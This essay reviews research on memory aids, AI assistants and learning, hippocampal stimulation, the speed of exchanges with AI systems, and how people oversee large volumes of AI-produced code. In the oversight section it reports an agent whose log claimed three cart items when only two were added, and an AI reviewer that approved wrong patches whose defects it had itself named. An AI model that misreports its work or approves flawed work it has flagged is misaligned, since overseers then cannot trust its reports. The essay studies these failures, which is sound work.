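Writing something down is the oldest way to add memory. Most people use a diary without training, and it can hold more appointments than they could remember. The benefits are clearest for people whose memory is poor. In 2001 Barbara Wilson and colleagues reported a randomised trial in 143 people with memory and planning problems, many of whom had brain injuries. A pager reminded them to do everyday tasks, such as taking medicine and keeping appointments. More than 80% of those who completed the trial managed significantly more of these tasks while they had the pager.

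Healthy people also forget things when they need them. Todd Rogers and Katherine Milkman (2016) gave café customers a coupon to use on a later day. Some customers also read that a toy alien would stand near the cash register to remind them. Of these, 24% used the coupon, compared with 17% of the others. Both groups had the coupon and knew what to do with it, but the toy reminded the first group of it when they could use it.

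Writing notes may help people learn, and having the notes later saves them from remembering everything. Keiichi Kobayashi's meta-analyses suggest that writing notes without reviewing them improves learning by about 0.2 standard deviations, while writing and reviewing them improves it by about 0.75. People took the tests in these studies without their notes, and reviewing also gave them more time with the material.

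When people can rely on an external store, they often remember less themselves. Sandra Grinschgl, Frank Papenmeier and Hauke Meyerhoff (2021) had people copy patterns of coloured shapes from a model. When looking back at the model was quick and easy, people looked more often and copied faster, but remembered the patterns less well afterwards. In 2014, Michelle Eskritt and Sierra Ma let some people take notes during a game of matching pairs, then took the notes away without warning. The note-takers remembered fewer card positions than people who had studied the cards without taking notes.

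The evidence from the best-known experiments on computers and memory is weaker. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner had people type trivia into a computer. People who expected the computer to erase what they typed later remembered more of it than people who expected the computer to save it. In another of their experiments, hard questions seemed to make people think of computers and search engines. A large replication project failed to repeat that second result in 2018. The project did not test the effect of saving, but in 2021 Schooler and Storm found that people remember saved material less well only if they regard the saving as reliable.

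Forgetting a saved file can also be useful. In 2015 Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone gave people two lists of words to study, one after the other. People remembered more of the second list if they had been able to save the first, apparently because they had stopped trying to keep the first in mind. An aid can therefore improve people's performance while they have it but leave them worse off when they lose it.

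### A fact nobody thinks to look up

An expert's memory, unlike a file, supplies relevant patterns without a deliberate search. When a chess master looks at the board, the position brings the relevant pattern to mind, often along with a good move. A master is usually estimated to know about 50,000 of these patterns, called chunks. If a beginner had them all in a book beside him, he would still have to notice that one of them mattered and find it, and he would run out of time before he did.

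The same applies to connections between facts. Suppose the analyst has 1,000 notes, and two of them together reveal that a customer appears under different names in two regions. There are

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

pairs of notes, and she isn't going to check them one by one. If she knows both facts, reading one may remind her of the other. If both are only in the file, she has to suspect a connection before she has a reason to search for it. A search box solves the problem of finding a fact once she knows what to ask for, which is only part of the problem of retrieval.

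Software can do some of the prompting. The café's toy worked because somebody had predicted where customers would need it, and a calendar works because the user knows when a meeting will take place. Reminding someone of a fact is much harder when nobody foresaw the situation that makes it relevant.

### Working with an AI assistant and then without it

AI assistants store facts and bring them up unprompted, but they also do some of the reasoning, so if people perform better with an assistant, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from memory. Experiments can at least compare how well people do with the assistant and how well they do afterwards without it.

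The largest of these experiments took place in a Turkish high school. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand students mathematics lessons with an ordinary chatbot, a tutor version designed to give hints instead of answers, or no AI. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without help, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had practiced without AI, and the tutor group scored about the same as those students. The chatbot gave wrong answers to many of the problems, which may have contributed to the lower exam scores. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, but students may also copy from them more readily.

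Adults show a similar pattern. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), working with the AI company Anthropic, had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant finished only slightly sooner, and the difference was not statistically reliable. They scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without the assistant. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code, but the developers chose how to use it, so this difference may have other causes. The quiz came right after the task, so it doesn't show what people would remember months later.

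André Barcaui (2025) assigned 120 students to study with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% of the answers right, and the other group got 68.5%. Only 85 students took the test, so the dropouts could have affected the result.

A widely reported experiment from the MIT Media Lab provides weaker evidence. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. But people can't be expected to remember the wording of an essay they wrote little of. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which the experimenters swapped the conditions. Critics have questioned the analysis of the brain recordings.

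AI can also help people learn. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with well-taught classes in a physics course at Harvard. All 194 students had one lesson of each kind, and they learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The tutor took them through the material step by step and made them attempt the problems themselves. The experiment covered only two lessons and tested students immediately, but together with Bastani's results, it suggests that what people later know depends on how much of the recalling and reasoning they did themselves. Self-testing works for the same reason.

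### Stimulating the hippocampus

Some researchers have tried to improve memory by stimulating the brain through implanted electrodes. For *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), Hampson, Song and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients whose doctors had already placed electrodes in the hippocampus to find the source of their seizures. Eight patients received the stimulation, according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018).

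The patients saw an image, waited, and then picked it out from several others, while the electrodes recorded neurons in two connected areas of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. The researchers used the trials a patient answered correctly to build a model that predicted CA1 activity from CA3 activity. In later trials they stimulated CA1 with the predicted pattern while the patient was looking at the image. Patients did 37% better than at baseline in the short-term task, and 35% better when they had to recognise pictures they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier.

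These percentages are relative to the patients' earlier scores, so they can make the changes sound larger than they are. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) gives the actual scores for a larger group of 25 patients from the same pool. It compares patterns intended to help memory against two controls: random or mismatched patterns, and no stimulation.

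| Patients' memory before the experiment | No stimulation | Pattern intended to help | Random or mismatched pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 61.9% | 75.5% | 56.4% |
| Normal | 76.1% | 83.0% | 75.9% |

Patients with impaired memory recognised about 14 more pictures per hundred, and those with normal memory about seven more. Since random or mismatched patterns didn't help either group, the gain doesn't come from electricity alone. The averages probably overstate the benefit, though. Some patients received a fixed pattern for each category of picture, and the researchers left out pictures of buildings because the stimulation had consistently worsened memory for them.

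Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested such fixed patterns in 14 patients. Memory changed significantly in 22% of the combinations of patient and category. Improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one, and nearly all of them occurred in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. At best, a pattern for "animal" helps the patient's own hippocampus store a memory of the animal she is looking at, because the pattern itself doesn't contain a memory of any particular animal.

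Another approach stimulates the brain without using a code for the content being remembered. In *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 50 epilepsy patients who learned lists of words. A computer monitored their brain activity and stimulated the left temporal cortex when it detected that they were likely to forget a word. Recall improved by 12.4% on average, while stimulation at random moments had no reliable effect. Patients who had recalled few words without stimulation gained 21.5%, and the rest gained 2.8%, which was not statistically reliable.

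Part of that difference could be chance, since people who happen to do badly at first tend to do better the next time. But patients who received random stimulation showed no such pattern. The result suggests that lapses in storing words, perhaps from wandering attention, limited the patients with poor memory. People who already store words well have fewer lapses for stimulation to correct.

Such effects may not require surgery. *Stronger memories through smarter stimulation* (Riddle, 2026) discusses a meta-analysis in which magnetic stimulation through the scalp, aimed at areas connected to the hippocampus, improved memory for events.

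None of this adds memory capacity as a second disk would to a computer. The patients still had to see each picture, store it in their own brains and recognise it themselves. An artificial memory would have to take in new facts, hold them outside the brain's own stores and retrieve the right one in response to a thought. *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls current memory devices largely exploratory, because scientists don't fully understand how human memory works. The experiments also tested only memory, not whether the patients could plan, reason or solve problems better during stimulation.

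### Long-term knowledge or working memory

On this evidence, knowledge limits skilled work more than working memory size does. The chess master and the beginner looked at the same board for the same time, and their results on random boards suggest that they had similar working memories. Faloon made a very large gain through practice while his general capacity stayed the same.

This only partly supports the idea that declarative memory is the limit. A master can state the rules and describe many openings, but he can't list his 50,000 patterns, and he recognises them faster than he could describe them. Much of an expert's knowledge is a perceptual skill, which takes a long time to build. A player who acquires 50,000 patterns in ten years learns about 14 per day. Here too, slow learning is a more likely limit than storage.

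The case for working memory is harder to judge because nobody has managed to enlarge it much in healthy people. It could still be the binding constraint in the strict sense. Someone who could keep 40 separate items in mind instead of four might reason far better, and might need far fewer chunks, which are so valuable partly because working memory is so small. For now, though, people can improve their knowledge and notes much more than their working memory capacity.

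Sometimes neither kind of memory is the limit. A typist copying a page has little to remember because the text is in front of her, so more memory would hardly help. A student who takes an open-book exam in a subject she has never studied will probably fail, even with every fact she needs on her desk, because she lacks the practice to recognise which facts apply. An analyst who has worked for one client for five years has that practice, but she may lose much of her advantage if she moves to a client in another industry, as Faloon did when he switched from digits to letters.

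## How much faster exchange with AI systems could help

While the analyst learns her new client's industry, she will probably rely more on her AI system, so exchanging information with it faster could help. How much time this would save depends on the task. Suppose she wants to know why sales fell in one region. She spends 60 seconds typing her request, 120 seconds reading the answer, and 300 seconds thinking about what to ask and what to make of the answer. The total is 480 seconds, not counting the time the system takes to reply.

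If she dictates three times as fast as she types, her request takes 20 seconds instead of 60, which saves 8% of the total time. An implant that sent the request instantly would save 12.5%. Halving her thinking time would save 31%.

That afternoon she has sixty small changes to make to a presentation, such as turning a bar blue. For each one she thinks for 1 second, types for 5 and checks the result for 2. The changes also take 480 seconds in total, but she spends 300 of them typing.

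| Improvement | Time saved on the sales question | Time saved on the presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Dictating at three times typing speed | 40 s (8%) | 200 s (42%) |
| Sending requests instantly | 60 s (12.5%) | 300 s (62.5%) |
| Reading or checking twice as fast | 60 s (12.5%) | 60 s (12.5%) |
| Thinking twice as fast | 150 s (31%) | 30 s (6%) |

Sending requests instantly would make her 2.7 times as fast on the presentation, where the channel is clearly the main limit, but only 1.14 times as fast on the sales question.

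Even the estimated 8% saving from dictation may be too high. If she decides some of what to say while she types, she will have to pause to think when she dictates.

### Where people's time goes

In 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, recorded the screens of experienced programmers working on their own projects. Those who could use AI tools spent about 4% of their time waiting for the tools to respond. By the speed-up formula, instant replies would have made them only 1.04 times as fast. Programmers now often leave AI agents to work for much longer, so this share has probably changed.

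Hussein Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to watch recordings of their own sessions with an AI assistant and label what they had been doing. The programmers had spent the largest share of their time, about 22%, thinking about the assistant's suggestions and checking them.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave about 450 professionals writing tasks such as press releases and short reports. Those who could use ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work higher. People without ChatGPT reported spending about half their time on a rough draft and a quarter each on ideas and editing. Among those with access, the share spent drafting fell by more than half and the share spent editing more than doubled. ChatGPT users still typed on ordinary keyboards, so they saved time because the system wrote much of the text, not because they could communicate with it faster.

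### Reading and listening faster

The analyst spends twice as long reading the answer to her sales question as typing the request. She could try to read faster, but *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, a 2016 review of the research, concludes that people who read faster understand less. Evelyn Wood began selling a speed-reading course in 1959, and developers now promise similar results from phone apps.

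Speed readers skip a lot of the text. *Reading Fast and Slow*, in The American Scholar, describes an experiment in which Marcel Just, Patricia Carpenter and Michael Masson tracked people's eyes. Speed readers covered 600 to 700 words per minute, compared with 250 for ordinary readers, by looking at a few words here and there. They could often get the gist of an easy text, but they missed details in the parts they hadn't looked at.

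Training doesn't seem to remove the trade-off between reading speed and comprehension for most people. In *Reading Speed, Comprehension and Eye Movements While Reading Japanese Novels*, people trained in a speed-reading method understood sentences poorly. One trainee in a second study read faster than untrained people and understood almost as much, but we can't tell from one case whether others could learn to do the same.

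People may be able to read a little faster than they usually do. In *Testing the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off in Reading*, 46 students read at speeds set by the experimenters, who highlighted the text line by line. As speed increased, comprehension stayed level over a broad range before it fell.

Primativo, Spinelli and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual and Cognitive Factors Imposing “Speed Limits” on Reading Rate*, tried to find out what limits reading speed. They flashed words one after another, so that readers didn't have to move their eyes along a line. People managed nearly 1,200 words per minute when the task isolated decoding, but only 800 when there were more words than they could hold in short-term memory. Memory therefore reduced the rate by a third, even though the task was much simpler than following an argument. Both rates are far above normal reading speed, so people can evidently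 recognise words faster than they can use them.

Results for listening are similar. Murphy and colleagues found little loss of comprehension up to double speed, but later reviews are less encouraging. ScienceAlert illustrates the results of a meta-analysis of 24 studies with a class that averages 75% on a test, with a typical spread of 20 percentage points. Watching at one and a half times normal speed would lower the average by about 2 points, and watching at two and a half times would lower it by 17.

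Huang, Du and Yang (2025) pooled 12 papers in *Facilitating or hindering learning* and found larger losses. Faster playback lowered scores by 0.41 standard deviations on tests of what students remembered and by 0.50 on tests of whether they could apply it. In the same imaginary class, those would be losses of 8 and 10 points. The size of the effect varied with the subject and whether the videos had subtitles, so there is probably no single safe speed.

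Working memory may explain some of the variation. Chung (2026), in *When fast becomes too fast*, showed 38 students six-minute videos at speeds from 0.75 to 2 times normal and asked them to fill in missing facts. In the half of the group with lower working-memory scores, recall fell at every speed from 1.25 times upwards. Their scores, as estimated by the statistical model, were about 78% at normal speed and 63% at double speed. The other half showed no statistically reliable drop at any speed. But at 1.5 times normal speed, the estimated drop was almost the same in both halves, so this small experiment is weak evidence that a large working memory protects recall at higher speeds.

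Playing several pieces of speech at once is another way to save time. In *Identifying the Desired Word Suggestion in Simultaneous Audio* (2025), 96 people heard different voices speak suggested words and picked the voice that said the word they wanted. Playing the words took 1.77 seconds on average when they came one after another, and 1.15 seconds when they overlapped with a fairly long delay between the start of one voice and the next. When the delay was short, people became less accurate with each added voice.

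The analyst would gain little from any of this. At 238 words per minute, she reads about 476 words in her 120 seconds. Listening to a recording at one and a half times normal speed, or 225 words per minute, would take her longer. Double speed would save her 25 seconds, or 5% of the task, but she would find it harder to go back to a figure she had missed. Asking the system for an answer half as long would save 60 seconds, provided that it left out only what she didn't need.

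Murphy and colleagues found that people can usefully spend the time they save on a second viewing. Students who watched a lecture again at double speed just before the test did better than those who had watched it once at normal speed a week earlier, because the second viewing refreshed their memory.

### Saying less to get more done

The analyst can also save time by saying less. The better a system can predict what she wants, the fewer bits she has to supply. Suppose it is 90% sure that she wants totals in euros. If she confirms this, her answer carries

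log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits

If she says no, her answer carries 3.3 bits, but she has to do so only one time in ten.

People do something similar when they talk to each other. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* discusses experiments in which one person repeatedly describes abstract figures to a partner. Someone may begin with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and after a few rounds say only "the ice skater". The description shrinks from thirteen words to three, a bigger saving than the analyst gets from dictation. An AI system that keeps a record of earlier sessions could let the analyst shorten her requests in the same way.

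A short message can also hide a misunderstanding. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* cites evidence that, among 100 people, a common noun such as "penguin" has between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings, and that each person assumes others share theirs. If the analyst asks for "active customers", she may mean people who bought something this year, while the system counts everyone with an open account. A longer request might reveal the difference.

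The system can also save her from repeating commands. Instead of typing sixty commands for her presentation, she could ask it to turn every bar for 2024 blue. If she took 20 seconds to type that instruction and still spent 60 seconds thinking and 120 checking, she would finish in 200 seconds, compared with 280 if she dictated sixty commands. So even when the channel limits her speed, a more capable system may help her more than a faster way to give commands.

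### Choosing a draft instead of writing one

Some systems offer several drafts and let the user choose one. A choice among four drafts carries at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the analyst picks the first draft 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, her choice carries about 1.4 bits on average. A 100-word email contains roughly 500 bits, at one bit per character. Nearly all of them come from the system, which uses her request and any information it has about her and about emails in general.

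This doesn't matter if she has no preference about the wording. But suppose the email has to get six points right, such as the price and the delivery date, and the system guesses each one correctly nine times in ten. If the guesses are independent, the share of drafts with no mistakes is

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

Nearly half the drafts therefore contain something she didn't intend. She has to read carefully to find it, which uses up some of the time she saved by not writing.

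Experiments with simpler suggestions show that this reading slows people down. Philip Quinn and Shumin Zhai (2016) had people copy text using a phone keyboard that offered word suggestions always, only when they were likely to be useful, or never. When suggestions appeared more often, people pressed fewer keys but typed more slowly, because they had to look at the suggestions and decide whether to use them. They still preferred having suggestions, so users' impressions are a poor guide to how much time an interface saves them.

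Giving people more options can slow them down. Daniel Buschek, Martin Zürn and Malin Eiband (2021) asked 156 people to write emails with zero, one, three or six suggested phrases at a time. Having several suggestions helped people come up with ideas but made them less efficient.

Suggestions also affect what people write. Kenneth Arnold, Krysta Chauncey and Krzysztof Gajos (2020) found that people captioning photographs wrote shorter captions when a system suggested words, and used fewer words that the system had not predicted. Unpredictable words carry the most information, so the writers probably left out some of what only they could have contributed.

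Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) tested whether a writing assistant's suggestions could change people's opinions. About 1,500 people wrote a short text on whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant that favoured one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side, and in a survey afterwards their own views leaned the same way. If the analyst accepts a draft that says slightly more than she meant, she may not notice, because she may already agree with it when she checks it.

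In Noy and Zhang's experiment, about two-thirds of the people with ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer without editing it. Their work still got good grades, but the tasks were invented, so nobody had a real client who wanted something in particular.

### Systems that listen while they speak

Most AI systems wait for the user to finish before replying, and take in nothing new until the reply is done. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* calls this turn-taking a "bandwidth bottleneck" that limits how much of a person's knowledge and judgement reaches the system. The company presented an alternative in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines drops a new, highly responsive model designed for humanlike interactions* (2026).

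Its model divides time into 200-millisecond slices. In each slice it takes in sound, video or text and can also produce output, so it can listen while it speaks. If a request needs longer reasoning, the model passes the whole conversation to a second model in the background, keeps talking to the user, and brings in the results as they arrive.

On one benchmark, the model began its reply after 0.40 seconds on average, while six competing configurations took between 0.57 and 2.14 seconds. Compared with a system that takes 1.18 seconds, it would save the analyst about 8 seconds over ten exchanges, or less than 2% of her 480 seconds.

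Letting an AI system interrupt could save a user time. Suppose she makes a spoken request that takes a minute, and names the wrong region in the first few seconds. A system that waits for her to finish may then answer the wrong question, whereas one that interrupts after ten seconds saves her the other fifty and the time she would have spent reading a useless answer. This is a good argument for the channel view, because the gain comes from the timing of the exchange, even though neither side speaks faster.

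The benchmarks can't measure how often this happens. One that Thinking Machines uses replaces the live user with prerecorded audio. *τ-Voice* (2026) tests whether a voice agent can complete customer-service tasks while handling interruptions. *μ-Bench* (2026) lists other benchmarks that combine simulated users with working software. These tests measure whether the system completes the task, but a simulated user has no train of thought to lose, so they can't measure whether a person thinks better or finishes sooner.

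Systems with good timing don't always give the best answers either. *InteractionBench* (2026) compared six systems that can listen and speak at once with a turn-based one that chains separate components together. Among the six, those with better timing also tended to answer more spoken tasks correctly. But the turn-based system had the highest answer score of all seven and the second-lowest timing score, and it started talking every time the user paused. The analyst might prefer it for a hard question she has already worked out how to ask, but find it frustrating if she needs to stop mid-sentence to think.

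Better evidence comes from an experiment in *Just Like This* (2026). Twelve people gave a computer instructions about graphics in three ways: speech alone, speech with pointing, or a fuller system for showing what they meant, as people do when they say "like this".

| Means of giving instructions | Tasks that people reported finishing |
|---|---|
| Speech | 17 of 36 (47%) |
| Speech and pointing | 25 of 36 (69%) |
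| Fuller system | 32 of 36 (89%) |

Only the difference between speech alone and the fuller system was statistically reliable. Attempts lasted 151 seconds on average with speech and 133 with pointing, but these averages include attempts that people didn't finish. The main benefit was that people could complete tasks they otherwise couldn't. On a task involving a door, 3 of 12 people finished with speech alone and all 12 with the fuller system. Speech is faster than typing, but some things are hard to put into words at any speed, as Musk said about his bouquet of flowers. Here, people could get around this by showing the computer what they meant, without an implant.

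### Losing the thread

Saving a second of typing or waiting may shorten the task by more than the one second assumed in the 480-second example. While the analyst waits, she may forget what she was about to ask next, or look at her phone and then need time to find her place again. If so, some of her 300 seconds of thinking are due to the slow exchange.

An early sign of this comes from IBM. In 1982 Walter Doherty and Ahrvind Thadani reported that people whose computers took 3 seconds to respond completed about 180 interactions per hour, while people whose computers took 0.3 seconds completed 371. That is 20 seconds per interaction in the first case and 9.7 in the second, so a response that came 2.7 seconds sooner went with a saving of

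20 − 9.7 = 10.3 seconds

Users also spent less time between getting a response and entering their next command. If dictation had the same effect, each second it saved directly would save 3.8 seconds in total. The analyst would then save about 153 seconds instead of 40, roughly what she would gain from thinking twice as fast.

That is probably too generous. People with fast computers may give more commands that each achieve less, and IBM had an interest in selling fast computers. The ratio also comes from short, routine commands, which are more like the analyst's presentation than her sales question.

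In a controlled experiment, Erik Altmann and colleagues (2014) had 300 people carry out steps in a fixed order and sometimes interrupted them with a brief typing task. Interruptions of 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people lost their place, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it. This fits the view that memory is the limit, because a short delay made people forget where they were. But a silent wait may be less disruptive than a typing task, and an analyst who can still see her notes may recover more easily.

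Zhicheng Liu and Jeffrey Heer (2014) tested how waiting alone affects work much like the analyst's. People explored large sets of data on a screen, and in some sessions the experimenters added half a second to each operation. With the delay, people looked at less of the data and made observations and hypotheses at a lower rate. Those who began with the slow version also made fewer observations in a later session at full speed. Half a second is very little compared with the 480 seconds in the example, yet adding it to each operation affected how much people discovered.

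A useful trial of conversations with AI systems would measure how long whole tasks take, how good the results are, and how quickly people resume after a break. *Souffleur* (2026) measured resumption time in 48 smartphone users who interrupted and resumed voice conversations using different displays.

Some users already find delays a problem. Thinking Machines quotes a developer's report that some people who worked interactively with another AI model found it too slow and got less value from it. The model did better on long tasks it carried out on its own. The analyst could therefore deal with slow replies by getting a faster system, or by handing over a bigger task and doing something else until it is finished.

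A slow channel occasionally helps people think. Kenton O'Hara and Stephen Payne (1998) had people solve sliding-tile puzzles on a computer. Some could move a tile with a single keystroke, while others had to type a longer command. People who had to type more planned further ahead and solved the puzzles in fewer moves. Likewise, if sending a question took the analyst a minute rather than a second, she might send one good question about the fall in sales instead of several careless ones.

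## What the answer implies for people who check AI systems

If the analyst sends her AI system fewer, bigger requests, each reply gives her more to check. Oversight means checking, correcting and approving what AI systems do, and one person may now have to oversee a very large amount of work. In May 2026 a programmer used a Claude model to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines and that he finished in 11 days.

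The reference article *Code review* recommends inspecting 200 to 400 lines of code per hour. At that pace, reading as many lines as the original had would take

535,496 ÷ 400 ≈ 1,340 hours to 535,496 ÷ 200 ≈ 2,680 hours

or 33 to 67 working weeks. The change Sumner merged added over a million lines, so reading all of it would take nearly twice as long. At its fastest, the AI system wrote about 1,300 lines per minute, enough to occupy between 195 and 390 readers.

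People can inspect code faster than this, but they seem to miss more. A study quoted on the blog mikeconley.ca found that reviewers who covered fewer than 400 lines per hour caught more defects than average, while those who covered more than 450 did worse than average in 87% of cases. Some of the fast reviewers may simply have cared less.

Reading the text takes only a small part of this time, and the rest goes to working out what the code does. If a line of code takes as long to read as ten words of prose, a person reading at Brysbaert's average of 238 words per minute could read 1,428 lines per hour. Reading would then account for 14% to 28% of the inspection time. By the speed-up formula, an implant that delivered the text instantly would make her only 1.16 to 1.39 times as fast.

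### How tests took the place of reading

Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. A test runs part of a program and checks that the result is correct. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same ones work on both the Zig and the Rust version. On one platform they make almost 1.4 million checks, but Sumner only had to deal with the failures. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. He merged the new version after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had made sure that the tests were really running.

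Two AI reviewers also examined each change. They saw the new code but not the reasoning of the model that wrote it, and were told to look for reasons it was wrong. Sumner compared a lot of the code with the original, but when a mistake recurred he usually changed the instructions instead of correcting the code. For example, when the model began writing long comments to justify workarounds, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within hours.

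Sumner knows of 19 things the translation broke, all since repaired, and says the new version fixes 128 older bugs. In July, Willison (2026) found signs of the Rust code inside Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on millions of devices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes both Claude Code and the model he used. There may be faults nobody has noticed, but tests evidently replaced most of a year's reading without any obvious serious failure.

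A translation is unusually easy to check, though, because the old program defines the right answer. The analyst's sales report has no earlier version to match. Someone has to decide what a correct report looks like before anyone can test it, and that requires knowing what the client wants.

### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

Most companies can't rely on such a thorough set of tests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technical chief set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a batch of changes that a developer submits for others to review.

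Developers started using AI tools at different times, so the researchers compared each one's output before and after starting, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes lasting differences between developers, but the exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use AI. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per month, or 2.09 times the baseline. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use accounts for a 1.46-fold increase.

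| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. Multiplying the two increases gives about 3.5 times as many lines per reviewer, but this is a rough estimate because it relies on medians.

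The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if people can carefully review only a limited number of pull requests and approve the rest without careful review. But AI reviewers may also have made the obvious comments first, leaving people with less to add.

On two measures, code quality didn't collapse. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. We therefore can't use the measures to determine what the missing human reviews would have caught.

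### Three ways to miss a fault

Suppose the analyst's AI system builds a sales forecast with forty worksheets that contains an error. She may miss it because she can't read all forty before her deadline, which would fit the channel view. She may read them all but not have time to work out whether each formula is right, which we would expect if thought is slow. Or her memory may fail, so that she understands every sheet but doesn't notice that sheet 3 counts sales in euros and sheet 31 in thousands of euros, because she has forgotten sheet 3 by the time she reaches sheet 31.

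Experimenters could tell these failures apart by planting some faults that are visible in a single sheet and others that are visible only by comparing two. They would record which sheets the checker opened and vary how much time she had.

| What limits her | Faults she misses | What should help most |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Both kinds, mainly on sheets she never opened | Less to read, or a faster way to take it in |
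| Speed of judgement | Both kinds, on sheets she did open | More time, or more checkers |
| Memory | Faults between sheets, even when she has read both | Seeing the two sheets side by side |

Extra time is an imperfect test, because the checker can make up for poor memory by rereading sheet 3. Putting the sheets side by side is a better test. If she then sees the conflict at once, she was short of working memory. If she still doesn't see it, she may not know that the two figures should agree, in which case she needs knowledge of the business more than she needs working memory.

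A checker can also notice a fault and approve the work anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave AI models patches (small changes to a program) that looked plausible but were wrong. In one setting, a model accepted 28 of the wrong patches, including 16 whose defect it had named in its review. None of the three limits explains this, and the researchers did not establish why it happened. A company could still reduce the harm by requiring someone to settle every reported concern before approval.

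### Summaries and samples

A summary gives people less to read when they check an AI system, but they may believe the system's report when it is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 participants, of people checking an AI agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, people and the agent tried to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant ordering food read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

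The second study compared summaries of finished work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. The flowchart encouraged this mistake because a sensible plan can still fail in a detail the chart leaves out. Similarly, reading a model's stated reasoning helps only as far as that reasoning reflects what the model computed.

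In the third study, an improved version of the list cut the average time people took to identify a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230. But they made only slightly more correct judgements, 37 out of 48 compared with 35 using the ordinary display. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the list and 3.6 with the ordinary display. The list seems to have helped people navigate without making them much better judges, although 12 people are too few to be sure.

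Reading a random sample avoids relying on the AI system's own summary. It works well when faults are common. If 1% of a program's functions are faulty and a checker inspects 300 at random, the chance that she finds at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

But if only one function out of 10,000 is faulty, the same effort finds it only 3% of the time. Sumner's 19 known faults come to about one per 28,000 lines. A reader who sampled 5% of the original program would have spent 67 to 134 hours and could have expected to come across about one of the 19. Sampling therefore works well for estimating how reliable a system usually is, but it will probably miss a rare, serious fault.

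### Critiques written by AI

A checker who can read everything but can't judge it fast enough could ask another AI system to point out problems. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had AI-written critiques. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites this work and a 2024 experiment that extended it to code, but warns that AI critics sometimes invent problems.

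Someone then has to check the critiques. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code with or without a ready-made review. Those who had one concentrated on the places it flagged but saved no time, because they had to verify its comments. When Meta showed reviewers AI-written fixes, reviews took 5.5% longer because reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes too, according to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025). The delay disappeared when Meta showed the fixes only to reviewers who asked to see them.

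AI reviewers also raise different issues than people do. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) examined 179 pull requests and found that ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions that human reviewers had made. It also made many other suggestions, about 40% of which were worthwhile. ChatGPT is therefore useful as an extra reviewer, but using it to replace people would risk missing most of the issues they raise.

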